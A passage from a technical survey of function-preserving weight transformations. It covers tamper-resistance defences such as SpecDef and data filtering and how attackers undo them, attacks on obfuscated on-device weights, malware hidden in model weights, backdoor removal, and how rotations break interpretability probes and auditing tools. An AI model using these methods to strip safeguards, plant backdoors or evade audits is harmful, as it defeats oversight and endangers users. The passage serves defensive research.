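Rosati and colleagues also tested ten earlier defences against the biology attack, and all ten failed when they varied the learning rate. One of these defences, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks. The TAR model scored only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but passed 60% after 66 steps at the highest. Some of the resistance in earlier tests may therefore have come from a poorly chosen learning rate. The attack on SpecDef failed even with three optimisers that take account of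 curvature. The best of them, Muon, diverged in every run at α = 100,000.

The defence barely affects ordinary use. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. Preparing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds. The main drawback is that SpecDef blocks all training, whatever the data, including fine-tuning for legitimate purposes.

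### The limit on SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues note that SpecDef is not secure, because an adversary could combine the compensated layers. No activation function separates the layers' two matrices, so multiplying them gives the original matrix, without the enlarged singular values. The researchers didn't try to hide the compensation, because they had proved a limit that would apply even if they succeeded.

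Suppose a network has n defended layers and M is the largest singular value among its weight matrices. The theorem says that adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers is enough to reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

without changing the function. With five defended layers, M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, for example, ten added layers bring it down to 100. The reason is that three factors of 100 multiply to a million, so several mildly stretched matrices can do the work of one extreme matrix.

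Squaring M only doubles the k an attacker needs. Reaching 100, for example, takes k = 3 when M is a million and k = 6 when M is a trillion. A companion theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the data and activation functions, a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. Putting the curvature elsewhere therefore wouldn't let the defender escape the result.

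The experiments fit the theorem. When SpecDef had changed a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one added layer was enough to restore training at α = 100,000, two at 1 million and three at 1 billion. Undoing the defence took more resources when it covered a whole model. For a 360-million-parameter model, restoring training took about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters at α = 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. At α = 10 million, the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

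That might deter an attacker with little skill or computing power. Rosati and colleagues recommend this kind of defence where there is no adversary, for example to keep a user from removing safeguards by accident, and say it would not stop a state that wanted to build weapons. Merging the layers takes even fewer resources, since it makes the model smaller.

### Hiding the basis in which an edit is simple

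Choi, in *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 report for an MIT course, proposes a narrower defence. Some cheap fine-tuning methods only multiply individual coordinates by learned factors. If the developer secretly rotates the coordinates before release, an edit that used to be simple no longer is. (Developers also use hidden permutations to keep the weights themselves secret, which is a different aim.)

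Choi analyses a linear model BAx with d hidden coordinates. The developer publishes RA and BRᵀ, where R is a secret rotation. A useful edit in the original coordinates is a diagonal matrix D, which turns the model into B(I + D)Ax. In the published coordinates, the same edit is RDRᵀ, which usually has nonzero entries everywhere. Someone who knows R can still make the edit by setting d numbers, but a diagonal edit made without knowing R can match only the diagonal of RDRᵀ.

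If D is trace-free, meaning that its diagonal entries add up to zero, and R is a uniformly random rotation, the expected share of the edit's squared size that remains on the diagonal is

2 / (d + 2).

For d = 4,096, the share is about 0.05%. With two coordinates and D = diag(1, −1), a rotation by an angle t leaves a share of cos²(2t). Its average over all angles is one half, which matches the formula.

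The proof calculates the expected square of each diagonal entry of RDRᵀ. Each entry is a weighted average Σₐ sₐxₐ² of the entries sₐ of D, where x is a random unit vector. The average of xₐ⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), and the average of xₐ²x_b² for two different coordinates is 1/(d(d + 2)). Because the sₐ add up to zero, the cross terms contribute −Σₐ sₐ²/(d(d + 2)), so the expected square is 2Σₐ sₐ²/(d(d + 2)). Without the trace-free condition, part of D could be a uniform scaling of every coordinate, which no rotation can remove from the diagonal.

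The defence has no such effect on dense updates. RDRᵀ has the same rank as D, and a low-rank update UVᵀ keeps its rank under any invertible change of basis, so a LoRA adapter large enough to express an edit in the original coordinates can also express it in the published ones. Rotations don't affect plain gradient descent, so full fine-tuning with it is no slower.

Choi also considers replacing R with an invertible matrix that stretches some directions much more than others. That can slow training in the published coordinates, much as SpecDef does, but an attacker can counter this by rescaling or using a better optimiser. An attacker who has a related public model may also be able to recover the secret basis by aligning the two models. The theorem is sound and easy to check, but the evidence comes from linear models, and the report doesn't test the defence on a language model.

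### Filtering the training data

SpecDef and secret rotations are designed to make a finished model harder to change. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because changing the weights cannot reveal facts the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test this. Their strong filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored many of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

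The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

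### Missing information and the speed of learning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether removing information can guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps. It uses mutual information as its measure, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another. If the training data is filtered perfectly, the weights have zero mutual information with the excluded documents.

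Function-preserving transformations keep this number at zero but can change the speed of training. A guarantee based only on mutual information would have to be the same for every member of an orbit, so it can't promise more steps than the fastest member needs:

guaranteed steps ≤ the smallest number of steps needed anywhere in the orbit.

This would be harmless if every member were slow, but a small example shows that some are not. Let the input x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the correct answer be x, and let the model compute ax with a = 0. Its output is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer. But the model can learn the answer immediately from its input feature x. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes a to 1, and the output is then always correct.

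In the model abx, setting (a, b) to (0, 1) or (0, 0) gives an output of zero. From (0, 1), one step of gradient descent leads to (1, 1), which gives a perfect answer. From (0, 0), gradient descent never moves because both slopes are zero. An evaluator cannot tell from the function, or from the information it carries, which of the two settings a developer has released.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from Deep Ignorance. They multiplied the queries in every attention head by a factor and divided the keys by the same factor, which leaves the attention scores unchanged. They fine-tuned all the weights with plain gradient descent on small batches of WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, and held out 100 questions for testing. The table gives results over three runs.

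| Model | Query factor | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. It could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though no data had been removed from the unfiltered model's training set. Slow learning therefore doesn't show that filtering caused the resistance.

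Rosati and colleagues go further and call the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Their experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. They trained models for 293 steps on the same kind of question as the test, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on scientific text for up to 10,000 steps. Before any rescaling, the filtered model was only 25 steps slower in the new attack, so there was little resistance for the parameterization to explain. Rosati and colleagues also didn't look for a rescaling that would make the unfiltered model learn faster, and a fair test would compare the fastest-learning version of each model. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower on the held-out questions, though with only 100 questions that gap could be due to chance.

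The effect of rescaling on training speed is clearer in the smaller experiments. After an unlearning method suppressed some categories in a tiny BERT model, retraining restored them in 280 steps. A rescaled copy with the same outputs needed 25 steps, though this comparison used a single run. Copies of a 14-million-parameter language model took between 865 and 1,825 steps to memorise the same random associations, depending only on the scale of their queries and keys.

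Filtering still has an advantage over a lock such as SpecDef. An attacker who rewrites the weights can speed up learning, but still has to find the missing facts and put them in the training data or the prompt. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can be useful, but they object to treating the absence of information as a guarantee of slow recovery.

Evaluators could reduce the problem by trying several rescalings of each model and reporting the fastest attack. They could also use an optimiser that doesn't depend on the coordinates, such as natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. Exact natural gradient descent would need a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large for a language model. Rosati and colleagues leave open whether any defence can guarantee slow recovery against such an optimiser.

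## Secret rearrangements used by defenders

Defenders can use function-preserving transformations too. Developers use them to mark customers' copies of a model with permutations or to hide the basis in which an edit is simple. Researchers have also tried using them to hide a model's weights from the device that runs it, scramble malware stored in a model, and remove backdoors.

### Hiding weights on a customer's device

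A company that installs its model on a customer's phone can keep the weights secret by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the device's owner can't read. But this is very slow. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that an ordinary graphics chip (GPU) generated text 10 to 27 times faster than Intel's protected environment. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that running everything in the protected environment takes 112 times as long as normal.

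In most designs, therefore, the protected processor disguises a weight matrix W and sends the disguised version to the GPU, which does the heavy multiplication. The protected processor then converts the result into XW, the product of the input X and the original matrix.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that a disguise is useful only if undoing it takes much less computation than the multiplication it protects. Adding a matrix R of random numbers to W would hide W well, but it fails this condition because the protected processor would have to subtract XR, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. Permutation and scaling meet the condition. If D is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors and Π is a permutation, the GPU receives WDΠ, and the protected processor only has to reorder the columns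 of the result and divide each by its factor.

Permuting and scaling the columns of a weight matrix hides less than it seems to, because each column keeps its direction, apart from a possible reversal of sign. Most private models are fine-tuned from public ones, and fine-tuning changes these directions only slightly, so they stay close to those in the public model.

Suppose W has the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the GPU receives them rescaled and swapped, as (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The corresponding columns of the public base model are (3.1, 3.9) and (1, 0.1). The cosine similarity of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.9996 with the first public column and 0.68 with the second, so the correct match is obvious. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes accidental matches much less likely.

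Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, used this weakness to break five widely used schemes. They then proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column:

wᵢ → pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.

This changes the columns' directions, and the protected processor can correct for it with little computation because it only has to compute Xv. In a test on an Intel chip, Wang and colleagues found that ArrowCloak reduced the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model in the protected environment.

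Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same vector to every column, so that vector's direction stands out in the matrix as a whole. An attacker can estimate the direction, ignore it, and match what remains of each column to the public base model. In six tests on language and image models, this recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden order. The three reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

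ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Showing this requires a proof that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble learning with errors, which does not show how hard it is to solve.

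The attack depends on having a closely related reference model. Liu and colleagues recovered the whole hidden order using the exact public GPT-2 model that the private one came from, but only 0.09% of it using a separately trained GPT-2 model of the same architecture. The number of possible orderings is a poor guide to security, because an attacker with a closely related public model can find a secret permutation among 768! possibilities in seconds.

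### Which disguises hold

Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found that they draw on only four operations: permutation, scaling, a sparse mask S that changes a few entries, and a low-rank mask L that adds multiples of a few shared vectors. Six of the schemes use just one of these, and ArrowCloak combines three. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four, in any order and number, can be written as

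(W + S + L)DΠ.

So if this form is insecure, combining the four operations in a different way won't help. The table shows what each operation leaves visible and includes a fifth operation that Zhou and colleagues propose.

| Disguise | What the GPU receives | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | WΠ | Every column, in a different order |
| Scaling | WD | The direction of every column |
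| Sparse mask | W + S | Nearly every entry |
| Low-rank mask | W + L | Every column, except its part along a few shared directions |
| Mixing | M₁⁻¹WM₂ | Combinations of several rows and columns |

The researchers attacked five of the schemes and the general form, using the public base model and at most 1% of the private training data. The copies they recovered averaged 90% to 91% accuracy on language and image tasks. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 91%, and one with only the base model and the same data 62.5%.

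The attack thus depends on each disguised column still corresponding to one original column. Mixing columns together would not be a symmetry of a ReLU network, but here the protected processor undoes the mixing before applying the activation function. When Zhou and colleagues mixed both rows and columns, the same attack produced copies with an average accuracy of 62%, no better than starting from the base model. The mixing took about as much time as ArrowCloak.

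It's too early to say that mixing is secure. The researchers ran the attack unchanged and left attacks designed for mixing to future work. ArrowCloak also resisted the attack its designers had in mind. Since the private weights are close to the public ones, an attacker can still learn a good deal from the base model about how the columns were mixed.

Changing the secret more often can weaken the protection, because each change gives the device's owner another disguised view of the same weights, and comparing the views can help separate the weights from the masks. Stronger masks also require more computation. Liu and colleagues found that adding multiples of 512 secret vectors instead of one reduced a copy's agreement with the original to 48% on a two-way classification task, about chance. But undoing that mask takes the protected processor about as much arithmetic as doing all the protected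 multiplications itself.

A model with no public relative can also be attacked. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies systems that save time by building all their random noise from a small stored set of vectors. The noise always lies in the same few dimensions, so an attacker who watches enough runs can identify those dimensions and recover the secret permutations. The attack took about six minutes for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and required no reference model.

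Using a new random matrix for each batch works better than keeping one fixed secret, at least for hiding a user's prompts. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, assume that the model's weights are public. A fixed secret permutation π of the weights is then useless, because anyone who sees both W and πᵀW can work out π. GELO instead multiplies the activations H by a new random invertible matrix A for every batch of text. The GPU computes AHW, and the protected processor multiplies by A⁻¹ to recover HW. An attacker can't work out A in the same way, because they have no copy of H to compare with AH.

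Even this can leak an invariant. If A is a rotation, (AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀH, so the GPU's owner learns how the coordinates of the activations vary together. Belikov and Fedotov therefore either use matrices that aren't rotations or add random rows to H before mixing. The method withstood the attacks they tried. It added 20% to 30% to the computing time in a controlled test, but sending data between machines slowed their full prototype much more.

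Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing weight-hiding schemes with security guarantees are slow, while the fast ones are insecure. For example, *Maverick* (2026) reports that MOSAIC, a heavier masking scheme, needed three untrusted GPUs alongside the trusted one because its masked weights were about 290 gigabytes.

Protecting the GPU itself is simpler where the hardware is available. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the protected mode of NVIDIA's Hopper chips adds less than 7% overhead to most language-model queries. But most phones and laptops have no such GPU, and a protected chip can still leak information through side channels such as timing.

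### Scrambling malware hidden in weights

Attackers can hide a program in a model's weights, for instance in the last digits of each number, with little effect on the model's accuracy. A small piece of code then extracts the program and runs it on the computer of whoever downloaded the model. The code reads the weights in a fixed order, so shuffling them can ruin the hidden program, just as it can ruin a watermark.

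*NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) turns this into a defence by randomly permuting the neurons and attention heads of every downloaded model, without first checking it for anything suspicious.

NeuPerm was tested against MaleficNet, an attack that spreads malware over many of a model's weights and adds error-correcting codes so that it survives pruning, fine-tuning and mild noise. The test used nine real malware programs to make 46 infected image classifiers and nine infected copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. MaleficNet can extract the malware only if the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 1. In the ImageNet classifiers, the ratio was between 1.3 and 8.1 before NeuPerm was applied and between −56.1 and −8.7 afterward. In the Llama models, it fell from about 7 or 8 to between −2.1 and −0.9.

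The rearranged models worked as well as the originals. Three of the four image architectures kept exactly the same accuracy, and the fourth lost 0.002 percentage points. Llama's score on a question-answering test went from 18.09 to 18.01, well within the variation between runs. Random noise strong enough to stop MaleficNet reduced the image classifiers' accuracy to 0.1%.

NeuPerm has to move at least 40% of the weights to work reliably. It moved 76% to 100% of them in the image models and about 60% in Llama, so an attacker could try to fit the program into the weights that stay in place. In Llama, most of these are in the embedding matrix. Permuting the residual stream throughout the model would rearrange that matrix too.

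Gilkarov and Dubin also offer a proof that the hidden program is unreadable. If each of L hidden bits has a probability of at most d of staying in place, they calculate that the probability of all of them staying in place is at most dᴸ. With d = 0.99 and L = 1,000, this bound is about 0.004%. But the calculation assumes that the bits move independently, when all the bits stored in one neuron's weights move together. The proof also assumes that the attacker placed the bits without regard to the permutation and looks for each one in its original position.

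A payload that can be extracted without relying on neuron order would survive NeuPerm intact, just as watermarks survive a shuffle when they are stored in quantities it doesn't change. A defender could also apply rescalings and rotations, but a message stored in quantities that none of these transformations change would still survive. Removing it would require changing the model's function, for example by quantisation, which can reduce accuracy.

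Someone extracting hidden data could also undo the shuffle by matching neurons to a copy of the original file. This matters little for malware, because an attacker who could get that copy onto the victim's computer could send the malware directly. It matters more when someone uses a model to smuggle private data out of a company. The recipient may have a public base model to compare with, in which case shuffling the neurons before release might delay them only briefly.

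### Removing backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally except that it labels any picture with a certain pattern as a truck. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding images with the trigger and a false label to the training data. Permuting the finished model's neurons does not remove the backdoor, because the outputs stay the same for every input, including those with the trigger.

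*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a permuted copy of the model as a starting point for further training. Its method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), needs a small set of clean data, usually 5% of the training set. TSC first reorders the copy's neurons to make its activations as different as possible from the original's, position by position. Neuron matching solves the same assignment problem, but to make the activations as similar as possible.

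TSC then trains a curve through weight space that joins the original, θ_A, to the permuted copy, θ_B:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_C + t²θ_B.

The two ends stay fixed while training on clean data adjusts θ_C, so that models along the curve do well on normal inputs.

The two-neuron ReLU network from earlier shows why this can work. Its weights are (2, −1, 3, 4), and swapping the neurons gives (−1, 2, 4, 3). Both lists give f(1) = 6 and f(−1) = 4. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5), gives f(1) = 3.5 and f(−1) = 0, because averaging mixes the neuron that responds to positive inputs with the one that responds to negative inputs. Suppose normal inputs are positive and the trigger is negative. Training on normal inputs can restore f(1) = 6, but nothing in that data would restore f(−1) = 4.

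The first curve also damages normal performance, so TSC has a second stage. It takes the model at t = 0.4, reorders its neurons to match the original model's again, trains a second curve between the two models, and keeps the model at t = 0.4 on that curve. One round isn't enough to remove the backdoor, so for ordinary classifiers Peng and colleagues run three, with a little fine-tuning between rounds.

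In one test, the attacker blended a trigger into 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The trigger worked 94.88% of the time before TSC and 12.46% afterwards, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.76% to 91.12%. TSC reduced the success rate to below 15% for every attack on ordinary classifiers. It also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in CLIP, a model that links images with text, from at least 97% to below 2%.

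An earlier method trains a similar curve between the backdoored model and a fine-tuned version of it, without the permutation. It left the blended trigger working 93.10% of the time. This suggests the permutation matters, although TSC also trains six curves rather than one.

TSC lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet100, which has larger and more varied pictures, it lowered accuracy by about 4 to 9 percentage points in most tests. Some other defences lowered accuracy less there but left many of the backdoors working.

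Peng and colleagues also present a theorem about why TSC works. It shows that, under certain conditions, permuting the copy raises an upper bound on the model's average loss along the curve for inputs with the trigger. A higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss, so the case for TSC depends mainly on the experiments.

TSC doesn't require the permutation to be secret. An attacker who knows the method and has similar clean images can roughly predict the defender's permutation. In a test of this attack, TSC still removed backdoors trained to persist all along a curve like the one it uses.

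## Interpretability claims and the choice of coordinates

NeuPerm shuffles the neurons of every model it processes, so a published description of the model's neuron 512 will no longer match the neuron at that index. The description may still fit another neuron in the same layer. A rotation of the residual stream can be more disruptive, because afterwards there may be no single coordinate that fits the description.

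### Neurons and stream coordinates

A claim about a single neuron still holds after permutation, except that the neuron's index may change. If neuron 512 responds to French text, some neuron in the permuted layer responds to it in exactly the same way. Rescaling changes the size of a neuron's activations but preserves their ratios. It therefore doesn't affect the claim that a neuron "activates twice as strongly on French as on Italian", but it can make the claim that "its activation on French exceeds 6" false. In a gated layer, the scaling factor can also be negative, which reverses the sign of the activations and turns a neuron's highest values into its lowest.

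A rotation that mixes neurons together changes what the layer computes, because the activation function acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns two neurons' weighted sums of (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the sums are first rotated by a quarter turn to (1, 1), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Zhao and colleagues describe radial activations, which allow rotation because they multiply the whole vector of sums by a factor that depends only on the vector's length. A layer with a radial activation computes the same function if its sums are rotated before the activation and rotated back afterwards, so its individual neurons have no special status.

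Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", because rotating it together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. By that standard, the neurons of an ordinary feed-forward layer do form a privileged basis, because the architecture applies the activation function to those coordinates and not to other directions.

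A claim about one coordinate of the stream, such as "coordinate 1,200 records whether the text is inside quotation marks", therefore no longer holds after the stream is rotated. After a 45-degree rotation, for example, two coordinates each hold part of that information, mixed with something else.

A privileged basis need not be meaningful. A network could represent a concept as a pattern across a hundred neurons, each of which also takes part in many other patterns. The symmetries only relabel and rescale neurons, so experiments are needed to find out whether individual neurons are meaningful.

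### A probe after a rotation

A linear probe is a direction v that a researcher fits to labelled examples so that its dot product with the stream vector x, v·x, is high when some feature is present. Suppose the stream has two coordinates. The first is high for texts about chemistry and the second for texts in French, so the chemistry probe is v = (1, 0). An English text about chemistry with x = (2, 0) then scores 2, and a French recipe with x = (0, 3) scores 0.

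Now let R rotate the stream clockwise by a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (b, −a). The chemistry text becomes (0, −2) and the recipe becomes (3, 0). The old probe gives them 0 and 3, so it now detects French. The rotated probe Rv = (0, −1) gives 2 and 0, as the old one did before the rotation. The same holds for any rotation and any number of coordinates, because

(Rv)·(Rx) = vᵀRᵀRx = v·x.

In a real model, the old probe's score would usually be mostly noise from everything else in the stream, rather than a clear measure of one wrong feature. This is because a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions leaves v nearly perpendicular to the feature's new direction, with a cosine of around 1/64.

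A new probe fitted to the rotated copy works as well as one fitted to the original, provided the fitting method treats all directions alike. The usual penalty on the sum of a probe's squared entries meets this condition, but a penalty that favours probes with few nonzero entries does not, because a rotation turns a direction with few nonzero entries into one with many. The danger is in reusing a tool without recalibrating it. In 2026, researchers found that an auditing tool calibrated on one version of a model can fail on an equivalent version.

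Sparse autoencoders that read the stream have the same weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. These directions are stored, so they have to be rotated whenever the stream is.

Auditors can also misread directions for reasons unrelated to coordinates. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added at four different lengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Rotating these vectors with the stream would preserve these effects in the new copy. An auditor can therefore translate a direction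 perfectly and still be wrong to treat it as one concept. Steering lengths also depend on the scale of the stream, which a developer can multiply by a constant without changing the model's function. These lengths are therefore more informative as fractions of the stream vector's typical length.

### Products inside and between layers

Coordinates inside an attention head are even more arbitrary than those of the residual stream. Without rotary encoding, any invertible matrix can mix the entries of a head's queries, with a compensating change to the keys, and leave the model's function unchanged. A claim such as "entry 17 of this head's queries tracks verb tense" may therefore be true of one weight file and of no other equivalent copy. Rotary encoding limits the mixing to entries within the same pair. Each pair then contributes the same amount to an attention score in every equivalent copy,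 so a claim about a whole pair can hold in all of them.

Elhage and colleagues avoid the problem by studying products of a head's weight matrices. W_QW_Kᵀ determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_VW_O determines what it moves from them. A change of basis inside the head cancels in both products. A rotation Q of the stream changes W_VW_O to QᵀW_VW_OQ, which has the same eigenvalues. They found heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_VW_O, and suggest that such heads may delete information from the stream. Neither change of coordinates affects this evidence.

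Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices removes the rotation and gives tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest table is the embedding times the unembedding, which describes how a token affects the prediction of the next token without passing through any layers. It tends to capture pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

The same cancellation works between layers. If an early layer writes with W_out and a later one reads with W_in, their product describes how strongly each neuron of the first feeds each neuron of the second, and

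(W_outQ)(QᵀW_in) = W_outW_in.

Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Researchers can use them to describe a circuit, a set of connected neurons and heads that together do some job, without mentioning stream coordinates. The products and the eigenvalues still change if someone moves scale between a normalisation gain and the matrices that follow it. Multiplying the gains into those matrices before computing them solves this, as it does for fingerprints.

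### Sizes, differences and angles

Rescaling can change a weight's size arbitrarily without changing the network's function, so a large weight does not necessarily mark an important connection. The product of a neuron's input and output weights better measures the neuron's contribution. Rotating the residual stream changes the individual input weights of a neuron that takes input from it, but not the length of the neuron's input weight vector.

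The difference between two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, is more fragile. Researchers subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version to see what the fine-tuning did. In the HuRef experiments, the descendants of LLaMA-7B had cosine similarities above 0.995 with their parent. For two lists of equal length, that means the difference is at most a tenth as long as the weights themselves:

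√(2 − 2 × 0.995) = 0.1.

Shuffling the neurons and stream coordinates of one file reduces the similarity to nearly zero and increases the difference to about 1.41 times the length of the weights, with almost all of that difference coming from the shuffle. Applying the same permutation or rotation to both files is harmless because it permutes or rotates the difference in the same way. Applying the same rescaling to both changes the size of the difference, since making a weight ten times as large in both files also makes its difference ten times as large.

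The cosine similarity of two vectors taken directly from the residual stream is the same in every copy of the model that the known symmetries can produce, because rotations preserve angles and RMSNorm rules out stretching the stream more in one direction than another. The symmetries can change the cosine similarity of two queries, two values or two lists of neuron activations.

The angles between token vectors in the unembedding matrix can also change without affecting the model's outputs. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Dividing the first entry of the normalisation gain before the unembedding by 3 and multiplying the first entry of every token's vector by 3 leaves all the model's scores unchanged. But the two vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.8. Anyone who measures relatedness by angle would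 conclude that the two tokens were unrelated before the change and closely related after it.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that the ordinary dot product has no special claim to measure similarity of meaning. They want concepts that can vary independently of each other to come out perpendicular, and propose

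⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the example, Σ is at first the identity, so the new product agrees with the dot product and gives 0 for the first two tokens. After the stretch, Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the product is (3 × 3)/9 + 1 × (−1) = 0 again. The stretch changes the vectors and Σ together, and the two effects cancel. They would cancel for any invertible matrix.

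The model's softmax probabilities also stay the same when the same vector is added to every token's unembedding vector. Adding (10, 0), for example, turns the original vectors for the first two tokens into (11, 1) and (11, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Such a shift doesn't change Σ or the difference between two tokens' vectors, so comparing differences is safer than comparing the vectors themselves.

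### Coordinates that training favours

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. This suggests that the basis of the stream is not arbitrary in practice, though it is in theory. If it were, a feature would be spread over all the coordinates, and in a stream of 1,280 coordinates each would typically receive about 3% of the feature's magnitude.

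Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause. They trained a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the coordinates had at least one value above 6 or below −6 on a test batch. That threshold depends on the scale of the stream, so they also used kurtosis, which doesn't. For a vector with entries xᵢ and average m,

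kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − m)²]².

Kurtosis is high when a few entries of a vector are much larger than the rest. A vector with a single 1 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of 98. A random direction in a high-dimensional space has a kurtosis of about 3, so a stream whose features point in random directions should too. The trained model's stream had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

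One possible cause of the large values was LayerNorm, which treats coordinates slightly unequally. When the researchers replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, the large values were, if anything, more extreme. Another possible cause was rounding, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. To test this, the researchers rotated the whole trained model. Its loss changed very little compared with the baseline of about 3.02, and by less than it varied between models trained from different random seeds.

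They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the first, every block used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the large values reappeared in the coordinates where the blocks computed. In the second, each block had its own rotation, and the large values almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one. Blocks that share a basis apparently produce the large values together, and these values aren't necessary for the model's performance.

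The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent slopes. Suppose the slopes for two weights are 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1), whatever basis they are stored in. Adam's first step is the same size for both weights, so it moves them along (1, 1). In a basis rotated by 45 degrees, the slopes are 1.41 and 2.83, and Adam again takes equal steps. In the original basis, that step is (1.41, 0), so only the first weight moves.

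Caples and Neuhaus take up this hypothesis in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They also note that rotating the weights before training and reversing the rotation afterwards changes the result under Adam but not under gradient descent. According to Caples, a model is very unlikely to start with features that line up with coordinates, but gradient descent does nothing to remove any that exist. Caples therefore guesses that the alignment would persist if someone trained a model with Adam and then switched to gradient descent. It is still unclear how Adam's separate step sizes lead features to line up with coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues say they haven't conclusively shown that Adam is responsible.

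These results are the best evidence that some claims about stream coordinates are not arbitrary. Training does not pick a random point on the model's orbit, so "these 40 coordinates hold the largest values" can be a repeatable fact about how people train transformers, and it matters to anyone who wants to store the model in 4 bits. The model's function does not determine this fact, because a rotated copy gives the same answers without any large coordinates. A researcher can therefore use it when the file is as training left it, but an auditor can't count on it in a file that somebody else has handled.

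### The neuron findings of 2026

Around 2020, many interpretability researchers stopped trying to interpret networks neuron by neuron because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

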